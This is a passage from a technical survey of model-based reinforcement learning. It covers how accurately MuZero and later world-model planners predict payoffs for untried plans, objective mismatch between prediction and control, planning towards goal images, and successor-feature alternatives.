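Q(a) is the average payoff of the simulations that took action a, rescaled to between 0 and 1. P(a) is the prior, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried a at this node, and N is the sum of N(a) over all actions there. The bracket stays close to 1.25 unless the search is very long. When a simulation reaches an action that the search hasn't tried, the program calls the dynamics network once, adds the resulting state to the tree and passes the predicted payoff back along the path. MuZero ran 50 simulations per decision in Atari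 and 800 in board games, then picked an action at random, favouring those the search had tried most often.

The prior strongly influences this process. Suppose left has a rescaled value of 0.5 and right has no visits yet, which counts as a value of 0. If the prior gives each action a probability of 0.5, the search tries right on its third simulation. If the prior gives right a probability of 0.01, the search doesn't try it until about the 1,600th simulation, far more than MuZero runs. During training, MuZero adds random noise to the prior at the start of the tree, so the search sometimes examines an unlikely first action. It adds no noise deeper in the tree, so the search may never try unlikely actions there.

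In board games, the prior partly replaces the rules. MuZero gets a list of legal moves for the current position from the game, but has no such list for positions later in the search tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that this causes little trouble because the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games.

### Predicted payoffs for every short plan

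He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how accurate these predictions are. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, saving a copy of each agent at several stages. The versions they used are deterministic, so every sequence of actions from a given state has one true payoff, which the simulator can compute. The error is the gap between that payoff and the discounted sum of the rewards that the dynamics network predicts. This measure leaves out the value network, so it tests the learned model by itself.

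Plans that follow the agent's own behaviour policy should be the easiest to predict. For these, MuZero's predictions were almost exact a few steps ahead but became steadily worse up to ten steps (five in Breakout), the longest unroll used in training. Over 50 steps the errors were much larger. MuZero's model is therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected its data.

He and colleagues then scored every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in Lunar Lander and Breakout, starting from states the agents visited in normal play. Cart Pole has two actions, so this gives 256 plans per state, most of which a trained agent would almost never follow. The less likely the behaviour policy was to produce a plan, the larger the error in the plan's predicted payoff. This held in all three environments throughout training, and the trend seemed to become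 clearer over time.

Some of these plans may have been rare rather than new, since an earlier version of the agent could have followed them. Unlikely plans may also be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to experience. In Cart Pole, pushing the same way repeatedly tips the pole over, and a model can easily mispredict when it falls. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) found similar errors in three families of published models that generate images of Atari games. Across 26 games, a median of 70% of the error in predicted payoff came from the few steps at which a reward arrived or the game ended. In Seaquest, correcting three steps around a reward removed almost all of the error, while correcting three random steps removed little.

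To avoid testing plans that no sensible agent would follow, He and colleagues also took the model from one stage of an agent's training and used it to predict the payoff of the same agent's policy at other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the later, better policies. An agent with such a model can't find the better policy by planning, because even a very deep search won't select a plan if the model doesn't predict its high payoff. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for good and bad policies to earn different rewards.

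### Search without the prior

To see how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues ran what they call free search, a tree search with a prior that treats all actions as equally likely. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so any success had to come from the model. In Cart Pole, free search worked somewhat after some training, but much worse than the same search with the true simulator. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.

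The test is severe because the imagined futures ran for up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, while training had unrolled the models for only 10, 10 and 5. But the learned model also did poorly when the prior was restored. Search with enough simulations then beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by a small margin compared with what the true simulator achieved, and it never beat the prior in Breakout.

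In AlphaZero, the prior saves time by directing the search to promising moves. In MuZero, He and colleagues argue, it also keeps the search where the model is accurate. The prior imitates the behaviour policy that generated the training data, so the model has usually learned about actions with a high prior. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, the futures that the search examined with the prior had smaller payoff errors than those it examined without it. Adding simulations also did little to close the gap between search with and without the prior in the learned model, though it should have closed the gap quickly if the prior only saved time.

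The drawback is that the search rarely explores an excellent plan that starts with an action the agent seldom takes. MuZero therefore seldom acts on predictions about very unfamiliar plans, so its strong play is weak evidence that it can predict their payoffs.

*Skill-JEPA* (2026) proves a similar point for planners that choose among learned skills. The model's error on the planner's first candidates is at most its error on its training skills, plus a penalty that grows with the mismatch between the two sets. The bound covers a single prediction step and doesn't apply directly once the planner starts refining its candidates.

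### How far these results extend

He and colleagues studied three small, deterministic environments and one type of training loss, and they warn against applying their conclusions to agents that train with additional losses. They suspect that a model that also has to reconstruct its observations might generalise better from little data. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) had already trained such a version of MuZero on five tasks in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its model was slightly more accurate and the agent started to improve sooner on most tasks, but its final scores hardly changed. The experiment measured scores and not payoff errors on unlikely plans, so it doesn't show whether reconstruction reduces those errors.

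In environments that involve chance, part of the problem may lie in the loss. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that minimising MuZero's value loss can give wrong values even when the model contains the true transition probabilities. Suppose that going right leads half the time to a room worth 10 and half the time to a closet worth nothing, and that the model samples its imagined outcome with the same odds. If the network values both places correctly, the imagined and real outcomes differ half the time, and the average squared error is 50. If it values both at 5, the squared error is always 25. The loss therefore favours similar values for the two places, although their true values are far apart. This flaw can't explain what He and colleagues found, because their environments were deterministic.

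The evidence from Go is more favourable to MuZero's model. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave a fully trained agent up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as its searches in training, and it kept up with AlphaZero, which searches using the true rules. Across the Atari games, scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations per decision, and the agent did well with a single simulation, which means following the prior. The model may be less accurate in Atari. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), which examined the hidden states directly, also found better hidden states in board games than in Atari. It reports that the dynamics network loses accuracy over longer simulations but that the search corrects for some of the errors.

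The prior also guided the search in Go. The result shows that the model is reliable for moves a strong player would consider, including in positions that have never occurred before, but it doesn't show how accurate the model would be for arbitrary moves.

### What planning adds to MuZero

Hamrick and colleagues studied where MuZero benefits from planning by removing search from one part of the agent at a time. They used eight tasks: three that involve controlling simulated bodies, two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a small board. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0 and the full agent scores 100. An agent that looked only one step ahead when computing its training targets, and never searched when acting, had a median score of 46.7.

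Search can help during training by producing the targets that the prior learns to match and by choosing the agent's actions, which determine the data the agent collects. The table gives the scores of agents that used search for one or both purposes but followed the prior alone when tested.

| Task | Search for targets | Search for acting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
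| Go (9×9) | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

With search in both roles, the median agent scored within ten points of the full MuZero without planning at test time. Agents depended heavily on search at test time only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up and balance a two-part pendulum.

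Hamrick and colleagues also evaluated fully trained agents on the seven tasks other than Go. Search at test time improved scores by 7.4 percentage points. With 625 simulations per decision, many more than in training, the median score was 4.7 points below the agents' usual level, possibly because the model's errors accumulated. Searching with the true simulator instead of the learned model raised the median by only about 2 points, although the score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled. Some of the gain in Ms. Pacman came from information that the simulator reveals, such as when the ghosts will become dangerous again.

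These results help to explain how MuZero can improve so much with a model that misjudges plans far from the agent's current behaviour. Each search only has to find something slightly better than what the agent already does. The agent then acts on it, receives the real reward and trains on the result, so it learns from each small change before trying plans that differ more. Shallow planning can be enough for this, and even in Go and Sokoban, agents that looked only two steps ahead during training performed reasonably well.

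Errors in the value network can also make predicted payoffs wrong, even when the model is perfect. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the prior. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even in the true simulator, where the value network was the only learned part the search relied on. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each action once and pick the one with the highest value. An agent that did this performed much worse than one that followed the prior. The likely reason is that the value network is inaccurate for states that follow unlikely actions, so a planner with a perfect model of the dynamics can still misjudge an untried plan if it has to stop early and estimate the remaining payoff.

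### New mazes

Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether planning helps in mazes the agent has never seen. They trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones with the same game rules. Some of the new mazes came from the same generator, and others had a different, hand-made layout.

Searching in the learned model raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations per decision, but scores dropped sharply with more. Searching in the true simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, but their scores levelled off well below those of agents trained on the test mazes. With 3,125 simulations, scores fell even in the simulator, which again suggests errors in the value network and the prior.

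Hamrick and colleagues had expected planning with a good model to help more with generalisation. They conclude that search in a difficult environment needs a prior and a value network that generalise. They add that it's unclear whether an agent with both needs a model to generalise at all. The mazes come from one small game, and a later section describes tests of MuZero on Procgen, a larger set of generated games.

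### The ball that went through the cup

In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues trained networks to predict the next observation in five simulated continuous-control tasks, where actions are quantities such as the force on a joint. The training data for each task came from 500 episodes that a model-free agent had recorded at five stages of its own training. A planner then used the networks for model predictive control, with no learned policy or value function to constrain it.

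In four of the five tasks, the planner earned only slightly less than it did with the true simulator. When the researchers trained the networks on worse data, the planner still earned more in most cases than the best episode in that data. For most tasks, it reached a high reward with data from early in the model-free agent's training, when that agent still performed poorly. These results are good evidence that a learned model can predict the payoff of new sequences of familiar steps, since the planner found better plans than any in the data.

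The approach worked less well where the data left out whole regions of the task. With purely random data, the planner learned to swing a pole up on its cart but couldn't balance it, because random actions had never brought the pole near upright.

The planner failed entirely at the remaining task, making a humanoid figure stand up. It found a sequence of actions that, according to the model, would leave the figure floating in mid-air. Lutter and colleagues compared the reward the planner predicted with the reward it obtained. The planner rarely overestimated the reward when it used the true simulator, but it often did with the learned model, and at almost every step for the humanoid.

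Another task was to swing a ball on a string into a cup. In one common failure, a clear example of model exploitation, the planner tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The model correctly predicted collisions between the ball and the cup when it was given a sequence of actions. The error appeared only when the planner searched for high rewards and found actions for which the model failed to predict the collision.

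The planner did solve the task under suitable settings. Averaging the predicted rewards over several networks doubled the reward it obtained. It also needed a model that predicted in coarse steps of about a twentieth of a second. That model's prediction error was about ten times that of a model with finer steps, but the ball's exact path after a bounce hardly matters for this task as long as the model doesn't predict that the ball passes through the cup.

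### The gap in newer agents

Two studies from 2026 also measured the gap between predicted and actual payoff, in different kinds of planners. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small gaps on the Acrobot swing-up task, in ten test episodes for each of three training runs. It attributes the small gaps to a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step, and cautions that models of other environments may be less accurate.

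*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested whether planners that improve plans by following gradients exploit their model more than planners that sample plans at random. Every planner overestimated the payoff, by 2.05 to 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. Some overestimation was expected because the value estimate is biased towards the better outcomes in the data. The planner that combined gradients with sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone.

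An error that is the same for every plan leaves the ranking unchanged, but both studies measured only the plans the agent carried out. If a model underrates an excellent plan, the planner rejects it, so the error never appears in such a comparison. The measurements by He and colleagues are more informative here because they cover every short plan from each sampled state.

Replanning doesn't always make up for a weak model, either. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that saw only the first observation and then relied on its own predictions succeeded in 23% of episodes when it looked five steps ahead. Observing the real outcome and replanning after every step raised this to 30%. Looking thirty steps ahead without new observations raised it from 23% to 36%, even though errors have longer to accumulate. When the target is distant, a planner that looks only five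 steps ahead has trouble telling which plan is making progress.

### Better predictions without better control

The ball-in-cup model with the larger prediction error but the better plans is an example of *objective mismatch*. Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Training makes a model's predictions more accurate on average, but this doesn't guarantee better choices, which are what the agent needs the model for.

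Lambert and colleagues compared 1,000 models of a cart-pole task and 2,400 models of a simulated running cheetah, all trained with the PETS method. They measured the probability each model assigned to the observed next states and the reward the agent earned when planning with that model. Agents tended to earn more when their models predicted expert behaviour better. There was no clear trend when prediction was measured on data that covered the whole range of possible states.

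They also searched for changes to a cart-pole model that would lower the agent's reward without making the model's predictions worse. They altered only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The altered model predicted slightly better than the original on the validation data, but the agent's reward fell from 176 to 98. The agent's plans looked much the same as before except around one moment, where a small change in the model greatly changed the chosen action.

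A model can be accurate on average and still get wrong the few predictions a plan depends on, because those predictions may make up a tiny share of the data. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that the planner's loss depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans it considers. This agrees with the earlier argument that a planner can lose at most twice the largest prediction error.

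Recent models still show a mismatch between prediction accuracy and planning payoff. On Lunar Lander, *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) found that prediction error kept falling during training while the payoff from planning with the same model sometimes rose and then collapsed. Earlier versions claimed that a score computed from recorded data could identify the good models in advance, but the current version revises that claim. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) extends the finding to JEPA models, which predict their own internal encoding of the next image instead of the image itself. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that researchers who judge a model by how realistic its generated video looks repeat the old mistake of treating accurate prediction as evidence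 of good planning.

Lambert and colleagues tried to fix this by giving more weight in training to data near the best trajectory. The agent then learned the cart-pole task better from small datasets. But the method requires knowing the best trajectory in advance, and an agent that already knows it doesn't need to plan.

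## Tests with a new goal in a familiar world

MuZero and most of the planners above were tested on the same reward they were trained on, so some of their success may have come from repeating actions that had already been rewarded. Researchers can rule this out by training a model on experience of a world without the test reward, then giving the agent a new goal in that world and seeing whether it succeeds without further practice. Reinforcement of the plan can't explain a success, because the plan had never been rewarded for reaching that goal. The latent learning experiments with rats used a similar design.

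In these tests, only the goal is sure to be new. The training data might already contain the steps that reach it. Success is therefore better evidence that an agent can predict the payoff of untried plans when its model was trained on random movements than when it was trained on recordings of experts doing nearly the same task.

### Exploring without a task

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, ran an early test of this kind with an agent called Plan2Explore. It controlled simulated bodies, such as a running cheetah and a one-legged hopper, from camera images alone. During exploration it received no task reward and instead sought out situations that its model couldn't yet predict. Five small networks each predicted an encoding of the next image, and the agent's exploration reward was the variance of their predictions:

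exploration reward = Σ (prediction of network k − average prediction)² / (5 − 1)

The networks start from different settings, so their predictions differ in situations with little training data. With enough data the predictions converge, even where chance is involved, because all the networks learn to predict the average outcome. An agent that sought out large prediction errors instead could keep returning to a source of pure noise.

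After exploration, the researchers supplied the reward function for a task. The program used it to calculate rewards for the steps in the agent's memory and trained a network to predict reward from the model's *latent states*, the compact lists of numbers the model uses to represent a situation. It then trained a new policy inside the model. That policy had to perform the task in the simulator without any practice there.

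After 3.5 million steps of exploration, Plan2Explore averaged 564 out of a possible 1,000 points across 20 tasks. Dreamer, the agent it is based on, averaged 695 with the task reward available throughout training. A model trained on random movements averaged 342. On the cheetah running task, Plan2Explore scored 784, Dreamer scored 889 and the random-movement model scored less than 1. The gap between Plan2Explore and Dreamer was much wider on some other tasks. On walking with a four-legged body, Plan2Explore scored 183 and Dreamer scored 921, perhaps because a search for novelty rarely produces anything like a steady walk.

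Another version of the agent looked for novelty only one step beyond the states in its memory. It scored 9 on running and 41 on hopping, compared with 784 and 433 for the full agent. Planning several steps ahead therefore helped the agent collect useful data before it had a task.

Sekar and colleagues also tested a Dreamer agent that had collected its data while being rewarded for running forward. They used its model for three new tasks: running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. The agent did about as badly as one with randomly collected data, while Plan2Explore did well on all three. The likely reason is that the reward for running forward kept the agent from collecting data about other movements. Even though the body and the physics were the same in all four tasks, the model needed data from the parts of the world that the new goal involved.

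### Cross-entropy planning

Plan2Explore has to train a new policy for every goal. A planner can instead use the model to search for a good sequence of actions when it receives the goal. In *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the goal is a picture of the desired result, such as a T-shaped block in a particular position. DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a large collection of images, turns each picture into a latent state. A second network learns to predict the next latent state from recent latent states and actions. Its training data contain images and actions but no rewards.

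The planner judges an action sequence by how close the model predicts it will come to the goal:

cost = (distance between the predicted final latent state and the goal's latent state)²

It looks for a sequence with a low cost by the *cross-entropy method*, which works as follows:

1. The program encodes the current image and the goal image.
2. It draws a batch of action sequences at random from a bell-shaped distribution.
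3. The model predicts where each sequence leads, one step at a time, taking each predicted latent state as the starting point for the next.
4. The program calculates the cost of every sequence and keeps the few with the lowest cost.
5. It refits the distribution to the mean and spread of those few, draws a new batch and repeats the scoring for a set number of rounds.
6. The agent executes the first part of the resulting plan, observes where it has ended up and starts again.

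Suppose a gripper has to move 6 cm to the right in two moves, and the first batch contains the sequences (−2, 1), (1, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 3), in centimetres. The model predicts that they end at −1, 1, 4 and 5, so their costs, the squared distances from 6, are 49, 25, 4 and 1. The program keeps the last two, whose average is (2.5, 2), and draws the next batch around that average. The new sequences end at about 4.5 cm on average, and further rounds bring them closer to 6. The agent can rank these sequences even if it has never tried them, as long as the model is right about single moves.

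In a timing test, DINO-WM took 53 seconds to run 10 rounds of 100 sequences each. Observing the result and replanning improved success considerably in some tasks. In a world of two rooms joined by a door, the program succeeded 74% of the time when it executed a whole plan without looking and 96% when it replanned. Zhou and colleagues also tried adjusting the actions by following the gradient of the cost. In a maze, this succeeded in 22% of attempts, compared with 80% for the cross-entropy method without replanning.

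### Goals set as pictures

Zhou and colleagues compared DINO-WM with three earlier agents that learn world models. All trained on the same recordings without rewards and then planned towards the goal image. The table gives the percentage of 50 test goals each agent reached.

| Task | DINO-WM | DreamerV3 | IRIS | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a ball through a maze | 98 | 100 | 74 | 0 |
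| Going through a door to another room | 96 | 100 | 4 | 0 |
| Moving a two-jointed arm into a pose | 92 | 64 | 18 | 0 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 90 | 30 | 32 | 0 |

The data for the maze and the two rooms came from about 2,000 random trajectories each. Random movements seldom resemble a direct route to a distant goal, so the plans in these tasks are good examples of new sequences of familiar steps. The result for the T-shaped block is less clear, because its 18,500 recordings were replays of expert demonstrations with added noise, and some may have come close to the plans that the test required. Success on this task rose from 8% with 200 recordings to 72% with 5,000 and 92% with the full set.

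The planner did worse when objects changed as well as goals. It reached 82% of goals when the wall and the door were in positions it had never seen, but only 34% with blocks of unfamiliar shapes. The models for the unfamiliar shapes also learned from random pushes instead of noisy demonstrations, so the drop from 90% may not be due to the shapes alone.

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the same kind of planning to real robot arms. Its vision network learned from a large collection of videos, most of them unrelated to robots. A second network, with about 300 million parameters, then learned what actions do from 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The recordings included failed attempts, and the training used no information about tasks, rewards or success.

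The researchers then ran the planner on arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the recordings. In all three reaching tests, the planner brought the gripper to within 4 cm of the position in the goal image, and the distance shrank with every move. These tests require little foresight, since each move that brings the gripper closer is also a good move in the long run. The planner considered only moves of up to about 13 cm, because larger ones were rare in the training data. This limited the search to moves for which the model was likely to be accurate, much as the policy prior does in MuZero.

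### One model for many worlds

These planners need a separate model for each kind of robot or game because the same numbers can mean a distance in one and a force in another. *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by describing every action in words, such as "move 2 left and 4 up". A small language model then predicts the next latent state from the current one and the description. LaLa-World was trained on seven sets of simulated and real robot recordings, along with captioned videos and pairs of edited images.

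LaLa-World reached an average of 72.1% of its goals on five simulated tasks, compared with 64.6% for JEPA-WMs, the strongest rival, and 62.3% for DINO-WM. Both rivals used a model trained specially for each domain. Adding the videos and images raised LaLa-World's average only slightly, from 59.3 to 61.6 on a different selection of tasks, but made it less sensitive to wording. When the researchers rephrased the actions, the average barely changed for the model with the extra data but fell by 6.8 points for a model without it.

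Song and colleagues also tested the planners in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen that was absent from LaLa-World's training data. LaLa-World succeeded in 40.6% of reaching tasks and 46.9% of placing tasks, compared with 15.6% and 34.4% for the V-JEPA 2 planner. The standard errors were close to nine percentage points, so the lead on placing is uncertain. On recordings from real robots, where the score measures how well the planned actions match the recorded ones, LaLa-World scored slightly below the best earlier model.

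Success rates from different studies aren't comparable. DINO-WM reached 90% of goals with the T-shaped block in its original study, but 66% when Song and colleagues retrained it without information about the robot's own position. Gao and Xu (2026) report 74% for it in *Fast LeWorldModel*. Results for another model, LeWorldModel, vary even more on this task, from 96% in Gao and Xu's study to 59% in Song and colleagues' study. A high success rate may therefore depend as much on the planning settings as on what the model has learned.

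Gao and Xu's own method addresses errors that accumulate when a model makes new predictions from its earlier ones. Their network takes the first k actions of a plan and directly predicts where the agent will be after all of them. Across four tasks, this raised average success from 85.8% for LeWorldModel to 90.5%. Because the network receives every action in between, its predictions don't depend on the agent's past behavior, unlike those of van Seijen and colleagues' two-step model.

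Their planner can also predict the end of a plan twice, once directly and once through an intermediate point, and penalise the plan if the two predictions differ. This raised the average slightly, to 92.0%. The penalty may work by discouraging model exploitation, since a plan that looks good only because of an error in one prediction will probably look worse in the other.

### What training by prediction leaves open

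None of the models that plan towards a goal picture learned from reward. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a planner of this type in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. They classify it as optimal control, which chooses actions using a model of the dynamics, because it uses no reward at any stage. The planner's success is good evidence that a neural network can learn enough about a world to rank untried plans for a new goal, but it doesn't show that an agent trained to collect reward would learn such a model.

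Plan2Explore comes closer, because it is a reinforcement learning agent both when it explores and when it learns the task. But its exploration reward was designed to produce varied data. The Dreamer agent that learned only to run forward is more typical, and its model was of little use for other goals. TD-MPC2 failed in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, but it relies on rewards to shape its latent states and the researchers had removed them, so its failure is weak evidence of what it would have learned with rewards.

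These planners also don't predict a payoff in the usual sense. DINO-WM scores a plan only by its final state, so a plan that wastes energy or takes a risky route can score as well as a safe, efficient one. Two situations can also look alike but be far apart in practice, such as two spots on either side of a wall. Sobal and colleagues' planner adds up the distance to the goal at every step, which favours plans that get close early, but it still treats a spot behind the wall as close if its latent state is similar to the goal's.

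### The model-free rival

An agent can also prepare for new goals without a one-step model to search, as the successor representation does with its table of expected visits. *Successor features* are a version for large worlds, in which the agent predicts a short list of features in place of visits to every state. Suppose the reward for each step is a weighted sum of the features φ, with weights w:

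r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · w

The agent learns the discounted sum of the features it will encounter if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy:

ψ(s, a) = expected value of φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …

The predicted payoff for any reward of this form is then a single multiplication:

predicted payoff = ψ(s, a) · w

In the two-room example, the features could be "opens the box", "pulls the lever" and "leaves by the left". If the agent's policy is to open the box once it is in the room, the features for going right are (0.9, 0, 0). When the box yields 10 and leaving yields 1, the weights are (10, 0, 1), and the predicted payoff of going right is 9. If the box is now empty and the lever yields 5, the weights become (0, 5, 1) and the predicted payoff falls to 0. That is correct if the agent still opens the box, but going right and pulling the lever would yield 4.5. The agent finds this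 out only if it has also stored the features of a policy that pulls the lever, (0, 0.9, 0), and compares the two policies.

*Forward-backward representations* cover a whole family of policies, one for each possible list of numbers z. Two networks, F and B, learn from recorded steps to estimate where each policy leads:

discounted visits to s′ after taking a in s ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training data that comes from state s′. The policy for z always picks the action for which F(s, a, z) · z is highest. When a new reward r arrives, the agent averages r(s′)B(s′) over its data, which gives a list z_r. Multiplying the expected visits by the reward and summing over all states then gives:

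predicted payoff = F(s, a, z_r) · z_r

The policy for z_r therefore picks the action with the highest predicted payoff under the new reward. If the networks were exact, this policy would be the best one for that reward, and the agent would have found it without search. In practice the lists are short, so the agent can't distinguish between two rewards that produce the same z_r.

Both methods learn from recorded steps, so they can predict the payoff of a policy the agent has never followed. They are model-free only in the sense that they don't represent the dynamics step by step. They do much of the work of combining steps during training.

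Sobal and colleagues compared planning with five model-free methods, including HILP, which can also take on new rewards without retraining. HILP learns a latent space in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them, and a policy that can move in any direction through that space. The method is closely related to successor features, with the direction as the weights. The comparison did not include forward-backward representations.

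The test world had two rooms with a single door between them, and the agent had to reach a random point in the other room within 200 steps. The table gives success rates, averaged over three training runs, for agents trained on ordinary data and for agents trained on data in which no trajectory passed through the door.

| Method | Ordinary data | No trips through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Planning in a learned model | 79.6% | 34.4% |
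| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL (one policy sets subgoals, another reaches them) | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL (learned values for each goal) | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL (learned match between states and reachable goals) | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC (imitation of recorded trips) | 86.0% | 8.4% |

When the data includes no trips through the door, it contains none of the successful routes. Planning, which searches through a model, can still find one. On this data it did better than the four methods that learn to reach specific goals, but far worse than HILP. With ordinary data, it was the least successful method.

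Planning also needed the least data, reaching almost 50% success with a few thousand recorded steps. When Sobal and colleagues trained the methods on several mazes and tested them on new layouts, only planning solved the task. This fits the successor representation's failure on the detour task, because its summary of future visits reflects the old layout. A one-step model that reads the layout from the image is more likely to predict correctly where each move will lead in a new maze.

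### Judging an outcome that never brought a reward

In each of these tests, the researchers told the agents what the new outcome was worth. Plan2Explore received a reward function that it could apply to its stored experience, and the planners received a picture of the goal. The agents therefore had to predict the outcome of their actions, but not its value.

In an experiment that raises the harder problem, rats learn that a cue announces a mouthful of extremely salty water, which they dislike, and they come to avoid the cue. Experimenters then deplete the salt in the rats' bodies, a condition the rats have never been in. When the cue next appears, the rats approach it eagerly, even though they have not yet tasted the salty water in their new state and all their experience so far suggested it was bad.

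AI researchers have debated online whether reinforcement learning can explain this. One side argues that a planner would behave like the rats only if it could look up the true reward for situations it had only imagined. The other side replies that many model-based agents can do this because their designers give them the reward function. AlphaZero, for instance, can check whether an imagined position is a win. MuZero has to rely on a learned reward network, which in the rats' position would have been trained only on examples in which the salt was unpleasant.

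The debate also covered how an agent searches. A tree search guided by a policy that has learned to avoid salt may rarely explore paths toward it, even if the reward function is correct. An agent that uses its model only to train a policy can't respond at once, because it doesn't consult the model when it acts. One proposed explanation for the rats' behavior is that the brain uses signals about the body's current needs to evaluate the thought of salt directly, so imagining an outcome can itself be rewarding. Standard reinforcement learning agents lack this mechanism, though designers could give an agent a reward function that depends on its current needs.

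Another solution is to ask a person to rate imagined outcomes. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes ReQueST, a DeepMind method for agents that must avoid dangerous situations without first trying them. A model of the dynamics, trained on random movements or safe demonstrations, generates imaginary behaviour. A user assigns a reward to each imagined step, and a network learns to predict these rewards. The agent plans with the model and acts in the real environment only after this training.

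The program chooses what to show the user in four ways. It generates behaviour for which several reward networks predict different rewards, to get the most informative answers. It generates behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which exposes cases where the prediction is too high, and behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which tends to include dangers. It also generates behaviour unlike anything it has shown before.

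Leike and Reddy tested the method with simulated users. In a two-dimensional world with a goal and a trap, the agent started in one corner during training and in the opposite corner, near the trap, during tests. Agents trained with older methods, in which users answer questions only about behaviour the agent has carried out, found the goal in training but never learned about the trap. They crashed in roughly 70% to 90% of tests and hardly ever succeeded. With enough questions, the ReQueST agent stopped crashing and reached the goal in about 60% to 80% of tests. In a car racing game with images as input, it earned up to about 1,700 points, compared with less than 1,000 for the older methods.

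The agent thus learned to avoid a trap it had never entered, which reinforcement of its own behaviour could not have taught it. But the user judged that the trap was bad, and the method depends on a model that can simulate the trap realistically. Leike and Reddy note that such models are hard to obtain for complex visual worlds, and that they tested the method in fairly simple ones.

### Why accurate latent models can fail to plan

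Even with the right goal and a model that predicts well on average, a planner can choose badly. In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace part of this problem to latent states that don't clearly reflect the effects of actions. For example, a robot might push a small cube left or right on a table, with a camera recording from above. If the latent state mostly describes the table, it will be nearly the same after either push. The model can then predict it with very little error, but the planner has almost no basis for distinguishing the two pushes.

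Chen and colleagues measure this by working backwards. They keep the trained model fixed, take pairs of latent states from before and after a real action, and train a small network to infer the action from the pair. The lowest error that any such network could achieve is:

lowest possible error = expected value of ‖ action − average action given the pair ‖²

A low value means that different actions leave clearly different traces. Chen and colleagues compared many models on a simulated task in which a robot arm moves cubes, and found that this measure tracked planning success much better than prediction accuracy did. Its rank correlation with success was 0.81, compared with 0.50 for prediction accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match in order.

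A model's predictions may also contain traces of the action that have nothing to do with its effect on the world, because the network that predicts the next latent state receives the action as an input. To detect this, Chen and colleagues trained the small network on pairs that contained a predicted state and then applied it to pairs of real states. For several models, it recovered the action almost perfectly from the pairs with a predicted state but did much worse on the real pairs.

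They also tried to correct both faults during training. On the cube task, the original model succeeded 74% of the time. Training it so that actions could be inferred from real changes raised this to 84%, while doing the same for predicted changes raised it to 78%. Combining the two methods also gave 84%.

The other two tasks support this explanation less clearly. In a navigation task with two rooms, training on real changes raised success from 87% to 92%, but actions were hardly any easier to recover than before, so something else may have caused the improvement. Training on predicted changes raised success slightly more, to 94%. In the task with the T-shaped block, the original model already succeeded 96% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

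Chen and colleagues suggest using their two measures to choose between models without running a planner. On the cube task, a score combining both measures identified the better of two models in 83% of cases, and in 99% when the models' success rates differed by more than five points. But they had tuned the score on that task. When they used it unchanged to compare models of two different designs, it identified the better one 69% of the time.

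## Tests with unfamiliar situations and changed dynamics

Most of the tests with a new goal used a familiar world. An unfamiliar world can differ from the training world in its layout or its rules. A new layout is like a second building with the same kinds of doors and boxes in other places. Everything works as before, so an agent can plan there if its knowledge of doors and boxes is general enough. If the rules have changed, the same action can have a different result, as with the hallway door that now opens onto a cellar.

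### New levels of familiar games

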